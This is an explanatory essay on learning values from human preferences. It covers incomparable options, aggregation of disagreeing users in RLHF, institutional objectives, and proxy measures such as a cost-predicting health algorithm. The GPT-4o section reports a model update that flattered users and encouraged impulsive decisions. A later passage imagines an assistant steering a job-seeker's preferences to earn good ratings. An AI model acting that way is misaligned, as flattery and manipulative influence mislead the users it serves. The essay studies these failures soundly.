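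Let D₁ be x's advantage over y on the first function and D₂ its advantage on the second. The person chooses x whenever *w*D₁ + (1 − *w*)D₂ is greater than zero. If *w* doesn't vary much, the chance of this is approximately

P(x over y) ≈ Φ((*t*D₁ + (1 − *t*)D₂) / (τ|D₁ − D₂|))

where τ is roughly the standard deviation of *w*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 0.25 into about 60%. The top of the fraction is x's average advantage. The bottom grows as the two functions diverge, so choices are noisiest when the values conflict most.

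If *t* is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the three offers give these results:

| Comparison | D₁ | D₂ | Average advantage | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 50% |
| A+ over B | 2.1 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 60% |
| A+ over A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |

The job-seeker had no preference between A+ and B, so neither choice was a mistake. But an observer who assumed a single utility function would conclude that A+ is slightly better and that the job-seeker chooses wrongly 40% of the time. This concerns Benavoli and colleagues partly because a system that treats its estimate as certain has no reason to defer to someone it models as error-prone.

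The observer could notice a problem in the third row. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rows imply that the job-seeker would choose A+ over A 60% of the time, but they always choose A+. Uneven attention can also stop the log-odds from adding up, so this misfit does not prove that the offers are incomparable. The extra $500 is easier to overlook when the offers differ in many ways than when everything else is the same.

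Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the current way of aligning AI systems with preference data is "flawed from the start". Their proof depends on the weights varying at random, although they cite work suggesting that other ways of making forced choices have similar effects. Someone who used the same weight every time would look consistent, and the observer would wrongly infer that they have a complete ranking. So forced choices can make incomparability look like either noise or a preference, and researchers who repeat a question would detect only the noise.

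### Letting people decline to choose

The obvious remedy is to let people say they cannot rank two options. An influential 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons allowed this but discarded those answers. Benavoli and colleagues instead use them as data. They simulated a person with two hidden utility functions, who could keep both options when neither was better on both functions. From 100 choices, their method recovered the general shape of both functions but not their scale, which choices don't determine for a single utility function either.

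Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, extend the Bradley–Terry model to four possible answers. Each option has a score on each of *d* objectives, and the model starts from the differences between the two options' scores. It then gives every answer a number:

| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| The first is better | Half the sum of the differences |
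| The second is better | Minus half the sum of the differences |
| They are equally good | α |
| They are incomparable | β + γ × √*d* × the standard deviation of the differences |

The constants α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its number, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

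For A and B, the differences are 2 and −2, with a sum of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If α is 0.69, β is 0 and γ is 0.5, the four exponentials are 1, 1, 2 and 4.1, so the job-seeker calls the offers incomparable 51% of the time. Replacing A with A+ leaves this figure unchanged and raises the chance of choosing the first offer only from 12% to 14%, so the model passes the small-improvement test.

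The extra answers still leave a lot undetermined. Drago and colleagues prove that, with enough varied data, the model identifies the sum of an option's scores, up to a constant. With two objectives, it also identifies how the scores differ, but not which objective is which or how large the differences are. For example, if we change A from (3, 1) to (2.5, 1.5), change B from (1, 3) to (1.5, 2.5), and double γ, the model predicts exactly the same answers.

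This matters if A improves by 1 on both objectives. With the original scores, A becomes (4, 2) and is still incomparable to B at (1, 3). With the new scores, A becomes (3.5, 2.5) and is better than B at (1.5, 2.5), because it scores higher on the first objective and equal on the second. The predicted answers are still identical, so this model cannot determine how much A must improve to be better than B. The problem is worse with three or more objectives, because infinitely many other sets of scores also fit.

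Another limitation is that the model measures how much the differences vary, not whether they point in opposite directions. An offer that is slightly better on one objective and hugely better on another could therefore count as incomparable to an offer that it beats on both. Drago and colleagues can rule this out only for two or three objectives. They also prove that any model meeting their basic requirements is hard to train, because training may settle on scores that no small change would improve even though much better ones exist. Their results are theoretical, apart from an illustration in a simple simulated grid.

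The model also assumes that people call options incomparable because their values conflict. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead do so because the question is ambiguous or they lack information. If the job-seeker declines to choose because B's advert doesn't mention the salary, the model would treat this as evidence that their values conflict.

Drago and colleagues cite three sets of experiments in support of letting people decline. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, found that people could become more likely to put off a decision when the experimenters added options or improved them. Someone who maximises a utility function and would accept A rather than wait should not start waiting because B is available too. Incomparability doesn't fully explain the result either, since accepting A is still better than waiting. People may dislike making difficult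 trade-offs. More recent research suggests that the link between conflict and delay is not very robust.

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) provides the most relevant evidence. It reports two experiments with real goods in which one group had to choose and the other could pay a small cost to put off the choice. Those who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they did make. Drago and colleagues add that a model with incomplete preferences explained this group's behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice.

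Part of this consistency may be due to selection. People who can defer will tend to skip the hardest choices, and the choices they do make would probably be more consistent whether the skipped options were incomparable or just hard to evaluate. But in either case, an assistant would benefit from knowing which choices its user finds hard. It could then ask the job-seeker whether a $500 raise would settle the choice, and whether they wanted to know anything else.

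## What does one estimate mean when stakeholders disagree?

Suppose a company builds one job assistant for thousands of people. The assistant can summarise job adverts in a short format, X, or a longer format, Y, which adds a line on whether the job allows remote work. To 60% of users, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.9, because the extra line is a small nuisance. The other 40% cannot commute, so X is worth 0 to them and Y is worth 1. All these users have settled preferences, unlike some annotators.

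The average utility of X is 0.6, and the average utility of Y is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. But if users always choose the format they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons gives X the higher score because each choice counts once, no matter how much more utility the user gets from the chosen format.

Noisy choices can reverse this. Let the log-odds of choosing one format over the other be β times the difference in utility, so a larger β means less noise. If β is 1, someone in the majority chooses X 52% of the time and someone in the minority chooses it 27% of the time. X then wins only about 42% of comparisons (0.6 × 52% + 0.4 × 27%), so the reward model scores Y higher. This happens because the majority hardly care and choose almost at random, while the minority's choices are more consistent. X wins most comparisons again only if β is above about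 16.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks options by *Borda count*, a score from a voting rule that here equals the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others.

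Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that options with more wins must have higher scores. At the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, and giving an option a higher score always raises its predicted share. They trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, but research on disagreement in RLHF mostly builds on the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

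The Borda count depends on which options people compare. Suppose users choose without noise and the company adds Y′, a copy of Y with a typo, which everyone likes slightly less than Y. X still wins 60% of its comparisons. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Y′, an average of 70%, so Y now ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about X or Y. Adding a copy of X with a typo would make X first again, with 73% to Y's 60%. This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, though someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

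The rule also rewards dishonesty. When the options are X, Y and Y′, the majority could pretend to prefer Y′ to Y. Y's average would then fall to 40% and X would win.

Shapira, Xiong and Singh write in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that a single reward model compresses disagreement into a "majoritarian compromise". Halpern and colleagues instead emphasise that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over polarising ones. Both descriptions can be right, because the Borda count is a majority vote when there are two options, but when there are many, an option that nearly everyone ranks second can beat one that a narrow majority ranks first.

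All this assumes that each option can have any score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, and Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that such a model can rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count agrees with average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. The two formats don't meet this condition, because being unable to commute matters enormously for X and hardly at all for Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

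### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a method achieves. If the company chose X, the ratio would be 0.94/0.6, or about 1.57. A method's *distortion* is the highest such ratio over all possible populations, assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the method has unlimited comparisons.

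They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. To see why, suppose β is 5 and there are 100 formats. One special format is worth 1 to about 20% of users and 0 to everyone else. The other 99 are worth 0.1 to the remaining 80% and 0 to the 20%. Every comparison then splits evenly, because the few who care a lot about the special format balance the many who care a little about the others. The special format has about 2.5 times the average utility of the rest, but the data give no clue as to which one it is.

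*Nash learning from human feedback* matches this limit exactly. It treats the problem as a game instead of scoring answers. Each player chooses a lottery over answers and wins when people prefer the answer their lottery produces. The method looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. Majorities can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each person's preferences are consistent, and in that case the lottery mixes the three. The lottery also wins at least half of its comparisons with the answer that has the highest average utility, which limits how far its own average utility can fall below that answer's.

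For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues first consider a model that is free to choose whichever answer scores highest, which is the Borda winner. They show that its distortion is at most the square of the limit above. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, show that it is also at most twice the limit, which is a stronger guarantee when β is above about 3.8. Taking the stronger guarantee in each case gives:

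| β | Lowest possible distortion, which Nash learning achieves | Guarantee for the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The limit rises with β because less noisy choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. But when answers are noisier, a method needs more of them. These guarantees are for the worst-case population, so Nash learning won't always do better. If users chose between the two summary formats without noise, Nash learning would pick X, just as RLHF would.

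In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its original mix of answers, called the *reference policy*. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this constraint, but that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The proof uses three answers, P, Q and R. Suppose β is 10 and all but one in 5,000 users value R at 1, P at 0.1 and Q at 0. The remaining users value Q at 1 and both P and R at 0. Nearly every comparison in the data is against R. Q wins about 2.5 times in 10,000 and P only 2.2, because the rare users nearly always choose Q over R. Q therefore gets a higher score than P. If the original model hardly ever produces R, the penalty keeps R rare and training pushes the model towards Q, even though P would give about 500 times as much average utility.

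### When the data match the model

The example depends on R dominating the comparisons while being almost absent from the model's own answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequencies in the two. If no answer is more than 20 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 3. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B. If the two distributions are the same, it grows only in proportion to β, the best possible rate apart from a constant factor.

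The reply is consistent with the original theorem, because Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and explicitly left the matched case open. Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and also analyse RLHF with *reward clipping*, which restricts how extreme the learned rewards can be. In the example with P, Q and R, if the data matched the model, most comparisons would be between P and Q. People would choose P over Q about 73% of the time, and the reward model would rank P above Q.

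The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users disagree. That seems fair if developers collect comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train, but it is less reassuring if they reuse comparisons of another model's answers. Even when the answers come from the model being trained, the guaranteed share of the best average utility shrinks as β rises.

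### Is average utility the right target?

All these results treat average utility as the true objective. To calculate it, we need to compare the strength of different people's preferences, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't determine the scale of each person's utilities. If we divide the minority's utilities by ten, their preferences stay the same, but Y's average falls from 0.94 to 0.58 and X wins with 0.6.

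The distortion theorems avoid this problem by assuming that β is the same for everyone. In effect, this assumption treats how consistently people choose as a measure of how strongly they feel. But people may also choose inconsistently because they are tired or find the question confusing. If β were 0.1 for the minority and 1 for the majority, X would win 50.5% of the comparisons, even though the minority still couldn't use it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that if a system gives more weight to strong preferences, it might cater to whoever has the most extreme views.

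The average also ignores how utility is distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Multiplying people's utilities together also ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Some conflicts remain even if we know everyone's utility. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One of them shows that four plausible principles cannot all be true. Consider these populations, where a welfare of 100 is a wonderful life and 3 is barely worth living:

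| Population | Why it might seem at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|
| 1. 100 people at 100 | |
| 2. 100 people at 101 and a million at 1 | Everyone in the original group gains, and the extra lives are worth living |
| 3. The same number of people, all at 2 | Welfare is equal, and the total is higher |
| 4. The same number of people, all at 3 | Everyone is better off, so this is strictly better |

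Population 4 must therefore be better than population 1. But many people also think that a small group with wonderful lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. No complete ranking can satisfy all four principles.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single objective function that ranks every outcome. Learning the function from human feedback would not help, because any complete ranking must violate at least one of the principles. Eckersley recognises that we could give up one principle, but thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree about which one.

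One alternative is a partial ranking, with gaps like those in the job-seeker's preferences. Eckersley proves that such a ranking must leave open at least two of the comparisons in the cycle. If it left open only the comparison between populations 1 and 4, the other three would still imply that population 4 is better. The system could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the four probabilities of violation must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated.

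The mathematics is sound and shows that the principles conflict, but we would also expect a conflict if one of them were false, so it doesn't establish that objectives should be uncertain. Leaving two comparisons open avoids ranking those pairs the wrong way round, but it doesn't satisfy the principles. Eckersley's case therefore rests on the judgement that rejecting one principle outright is worse than leaving two undecided.

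A system with a partial ranking must still act. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision and choosing at random, and admits that none is ideal. A hospital system that cannot rank two ways of allocating doctors will affect who gets treated even if it does nothing. Asking a person passes the choice to someone who faces the same conflict, but it makes clear who is responsible.

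The argument is also more relevant to some systems than others. Arrhenius's theorems apply to decisions that affect who will exist, such as long-term health policy. A job assistant rarely makes such decisions. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, and cites impossibility results about fairness, but each conflict needs its own argument.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. This is unproved, and the exception could be very broad. An agent that didn't know whether to cure cancer or malaria would want money and computing power in either case, so it might see anyone competing for those resources as a threat to both goals.

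### Keeping more than one number

A reward model can preserve some disagreement by giving each option a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. One version estimates a mean and a variance for every answer. It then predicts the chance that a random score for one answer will exceed a random score for the other. To measure how much of the variation the answers themselves explain, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate:

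r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's scores)

The method was tested on data in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The model wasn't told which standard applied. It had an r² of 0.89 when trained only on helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 when trained only on harmlessness comparisons, and 0.53 when trained on both, so the method detected that information was missing from the combined data.

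The extra information can also change which answer scores higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. A version of the distributional model that assigned probabilities to a set of possible scores preferred it in 32% of cases when it used average scores, but in 13% when it judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. The improvement therefore came from being cautious about disagreement, not just from recording it. With this cautious scoring, the model's accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

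This spread is different from uncertainty due to limited data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, also recommend predicting a distribution of rewards, but their aim is to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward model. More data should reduce those errors, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement between users who can commute and users who can't.

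A separate distribution for each option still doesn't show which users like which options. Suppose half of the users value P at 1 and half value it at 0, and the same is true of Q. The users who like P might also like Q, or the other half might like Q. The distributions are the same in both cases, but letting people choose between P and Q would satisfy everyone only in the second. In the first, the choice wouldn't help the users who dislike P, because they also dislike Q.

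If the assistant knows which group a user belongs to, it may not need a compromise. Giving X to the users who can commute and Y to those who can't would raise average utility from 0.94 to 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that does this for overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. The method learns a lottery for each group and combines the lotteries for all the groups a user belongs to. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The guarantee is much better for groups whose members share a favourite.

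Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning used one lottery for everyone. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the single learned lottery was worse than random choice for the worst-off group, although it raised average utility overall. The simulated choices had no noise, and the theoretical guarantees don't cover that case.

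For the method to work, someone must choose the right groups in advance, each group must have enough people, and users must be willing to reveal which groups they belong to. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a reward function for each individual, but warn that these could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

One could also learn several reward models that together reproduce how people split. In the example of two formats with noise-free choices, one model could favour X with a weight of 60%, and the other could favour Y with a weight of 40%. The assistant could then show both formats or ask which one a user wants. The weights measure the share of people who prefer each format, but not how much they care.

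The simplest safeguard is to keep the original answers, with an anonymous label for each person. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers instead keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training. The 42% who chose X would then be recorded as if they had chosen Y. This would also remove the record of which answers came from the same person. If everyone answers twice, that record can distinguish a population that is indifferent between X and Y from one that is evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. A developer could then calculate the average, or choose a rule that gives more weight to the people who would lose most.

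## What is an institution's objective, and how do its measures miss it?

Institutions are stakeholders too, but an institution has no single mind to consult, and the people who run it often disagree about what it is for. Imagine a charity that runs a job centre and wants software to plan how its advisers spend their time. The software's designer needs to know the centre's objective, and could look for it in at least five places:

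| Possible source of the objective | What the objective would be |
|---|---|
| The charter | Lasting work for unemployed residents |
| The leaders' intentions | Growing enough to open a second branch |
| The decision procedure | Whatever the board votes for, which this year is staying within budget |
| The centre's behaviour | As many placements a month as possible, because the city pays for each one |
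| The interests it exists to serve | Good lives for its clients, some of whom would be better off training than working |

The charter is public and hard to change, but "lasting" could mean six months or ten years. Leaders' intentions are more specific, but the director's private hope of a promotion isn't automatically the charity's goal. Clients' interests give outsiders a standard for criticising the centre, though they may show what it should aim for rather than what it does aim for.

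The centre's behaviour helps predict what it will do next. But if its objective were simply whatever its behaviour promotes, the centre could never fail to pursue its objective. If someone complained that clients leave their new jobs within a month, that outcome would count as a success. Some philosophers defend a more careful version, in which a group has goals if treating it as an agent with goals is the best way to make sense of what it does. On that view, the centre's goals would depend partly on whether it changed course after hearing the complaint.

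For software that acts on the centre's behalf, the decision procedure seems the strongest candidate, because the board has the authority to settle what the charter leaves vague. But a board's votes can contradict each other even when every member is consistent.

### Three board members and a welding course

Suppose the board's three members are deciding whether to fund a welding course. They all agree that the centre should fund it if it is both affordable and needed, and not otherwise.

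| | Affordable? | Needed? | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks the course is affordable and a majority thinks it is needed, yet a majority rejects it. Together, these verdicts break the rule everybody accepts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars call it the doctrinal paradox, since it can also arise when a panel of judges votes on each part of a case.

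List and Pettit had already proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. For connected questions like these, no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgements while meeting three conditions: it works for any consistent opinions the members might hold, it gives every member equal influence, and it decides every question by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that question.

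Boards can avoid this problem by giving up the last condition. In a *premise-based* procedure, members vote on whether the course is affordable and whether it is needed, and those answers determine the funding. This board would then fund the course. In a *conclusion-based* procedure, members vote only on funding, and this board would refuse it. The premise-based procedure also gives members a reason to misreport their views. The second member, who opposes the course, could block it by pretending to think it is unaffordable.

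A designer who knew all nine opinions in the table would still not know whether the centre's policy was to fund the course. More evidence about the members wouldn't help, because the missing piece is a rule for combining their opinions. The charity can supply that rule, and once it does, there is a definite answer. So the dilemma doesn't show that institutions have no objectives. It shows that majority opinion on each question does not always add up to one. (Adding up the members' utilities, as in the example of the two advert formats, is a separate problem.)

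Some philosophers go further and argue that groups have minds of their own. If the board uses the premise-based procedure, it is committed to a course that most of its members oppose, so the commitment seems to belong to the board rather than to them. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes this argument based on an empirical test, which found no such gap between the attitudes of groups and members, only a hint that people expect less consistency from majority voting than from an individual. The paper concludes that the dilemma is relevant to how we design institutions, not to whether group minds exist.

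The designer needs to know how well the group is organised, but can leave open whether it has a mind. *Collective Wisdom* suggests that a central bank's monetary policy committee may be organised well enough to count as an agent, while a random crowd of pedestrians is not. Software could reasonably serve the objective of a board that notices its contradictory votes and resolves them. If the board leaves the contradictions unresolved, the designer will end up choosing the policy.

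### Predicting cost instead of need

Even an institution with a clear aim has to choose something to measure. Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to select them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science*. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are used to score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

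The stated aim was to find patients with complex health needs, on the assumption that they would benefit most from the programme. The software instead predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, using the previous year's insurance claims but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

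Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' later costs and medical records. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

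This happened because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Even software that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated Black patients' needs.

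The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It doesn't describe what a new prediction target would achieve. To find that out, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

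| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected group then accounted for less of the spending. Whether that is a loss depends on the institution's objective. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme exists partly to save money, which makes cost reasonable to predict. But such programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore be a better target than total cost, even for a hospital whose only objective was to save money.

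Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

Outside researchers discovered the gap by checking the scores against diagnoses and laboratory tests. If they had checked only against actual costs, they would have found almost nothing wrong. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess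 by 84%, to 7,758. At publication, the researchers and the manufacturer were working together, without payment, to include such improvements in a future version.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a more direct measure of what its users thought, but that measure also went wrong. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, described the company's goal as helping users to "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

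A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

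Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the older signals and 5 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the user ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Training would then push the model towards flattery even though none of the signals had changed.

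Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results rather than the expert testers' impressions.

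The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training, so a flattering model could do well in both. The check on the hospital software had the same weakness, because its developers judged its predictions of cost by how well they matched actual cost. Users in the trial may have preferred the new answers at the time. Their approval counts as misleading only because OpenAI's stated aim was to help them, not just to please them.

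OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback after the release, and within two days its staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company then added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help less than the other changes, since some people could enjoy flattery for months.

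All this comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the thumbs signal caused.

### When people respond to the measure

A measure can also fail because people change their behaviour to score well on it. The hospital's patients weren't running up bills to get into the programme, but this kind of gaming did happen at Amazon in 2026. The company wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked their use of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes. In The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*, an employee describes "so much pressure to use these tools".

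Amazon employees built a leaderboard called Kirorank that scored staff on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI platform for developers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that some employees climbed the rankings by giving AI agents unnecessary tasks, which used computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. The *Financial Times* reported the practice, and a senior vice-president told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29. The company told Fortune (2026) that only some employees had used it and that Amazon discourages judging developers' productivity by token use.

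In October, Amazon published a memo to its engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, with an introduction by Terkowitz (2026). The stated aim is long-term results for customers, the business and its teams. These results are slow to appear and hard to measure, so parts of the company had counted tokens and code changes instead. The memo calls such metrics "deeply flawed" and warns that using them as targets could raise costs. But it says that the metrics correlate well with the results that matter, and that engineers and managers may use them with care.

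Both statements can be true. Suppose five engineers use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million tokens a month and make 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 useful improvements, so the correlation is perfect. Then a leaderboard ranks them by token use, and the engineer with one improvement leaves agents running on pointless tasks until they have used 10 million tokens. Nobody's useful work has changed, but that engineer is now in first place and the correlation has dropped from 1 to about −0.4. Even the original correlation wouldn't show that using more tokens produces better work, because the strongest teams may have adopted AI first.

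Amazon also shows how hard it can be to infer an institution's objective from behaviour. Frugality is one of its leadership principles, yet someone who watched only the employees at the top of Kirorank might have concluded that the company wanted to use as much computing power as possible.

The memo advises managers to check whether the heaviest users of AI are delivering correspondingly more, and to find out why the lightest users are not using it effectively. It also says that engineers who find AI doesn't help with their work should document why and tell their manager. Tilo reports that Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. Idle agents would inflate this number less, but engineers could still raise it by using AI for work they could do faster by hand.

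## Whose preferences count when preferences change?

In January the job-seeker asks the assistant for the highest salary it can find, whatever the hours. By June they want a four-day week. At least four things could explain this:

- They learned a fact, such as that the best-paying firms expect a lot of unpaid overtime.
- They matured, or thought harder about what matters to them.
- Their circumstances changed. Perhaps their father fell ill and needs care on Fridays.
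- The assistant influenced them. It spent five months showing them mostly part-time jobs, because people who apply for those jobs tend to give it good ratings.

New facts and new circumstances are easier to handle. The job-seeker may have wanted the same things all along, including a father who is well looked after, and a formula that covered overtime and family illness could have given good advice in both months. But if the job-seeker has matured, or the assistant has influenced them, the formula itself has changed, and the assistant must decide whether to follow January's or June's. (Someone still discovering a fixed preference has only one formula, which they don't fully know yet.)

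These causes often overlap. An assistant can influence people by telling them only some of the facts, or just by asking them to choose. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their original preference was weak.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model these cases as *dynamic-reward Markov decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and one reward function. In the dynamic version, the person's reward function can change, and the system's actions can change it. The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

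- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each one, θ, has its own reward function.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person, when in cognitive state θ, assigns to taking action *a* in *s* and ending up in *s′*.

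A person in one cognitive state can also rate what happens to them in another. For example, someone can say today that they would hate to be happily deceived next year.

Cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but they doubt current methods can separate the two.

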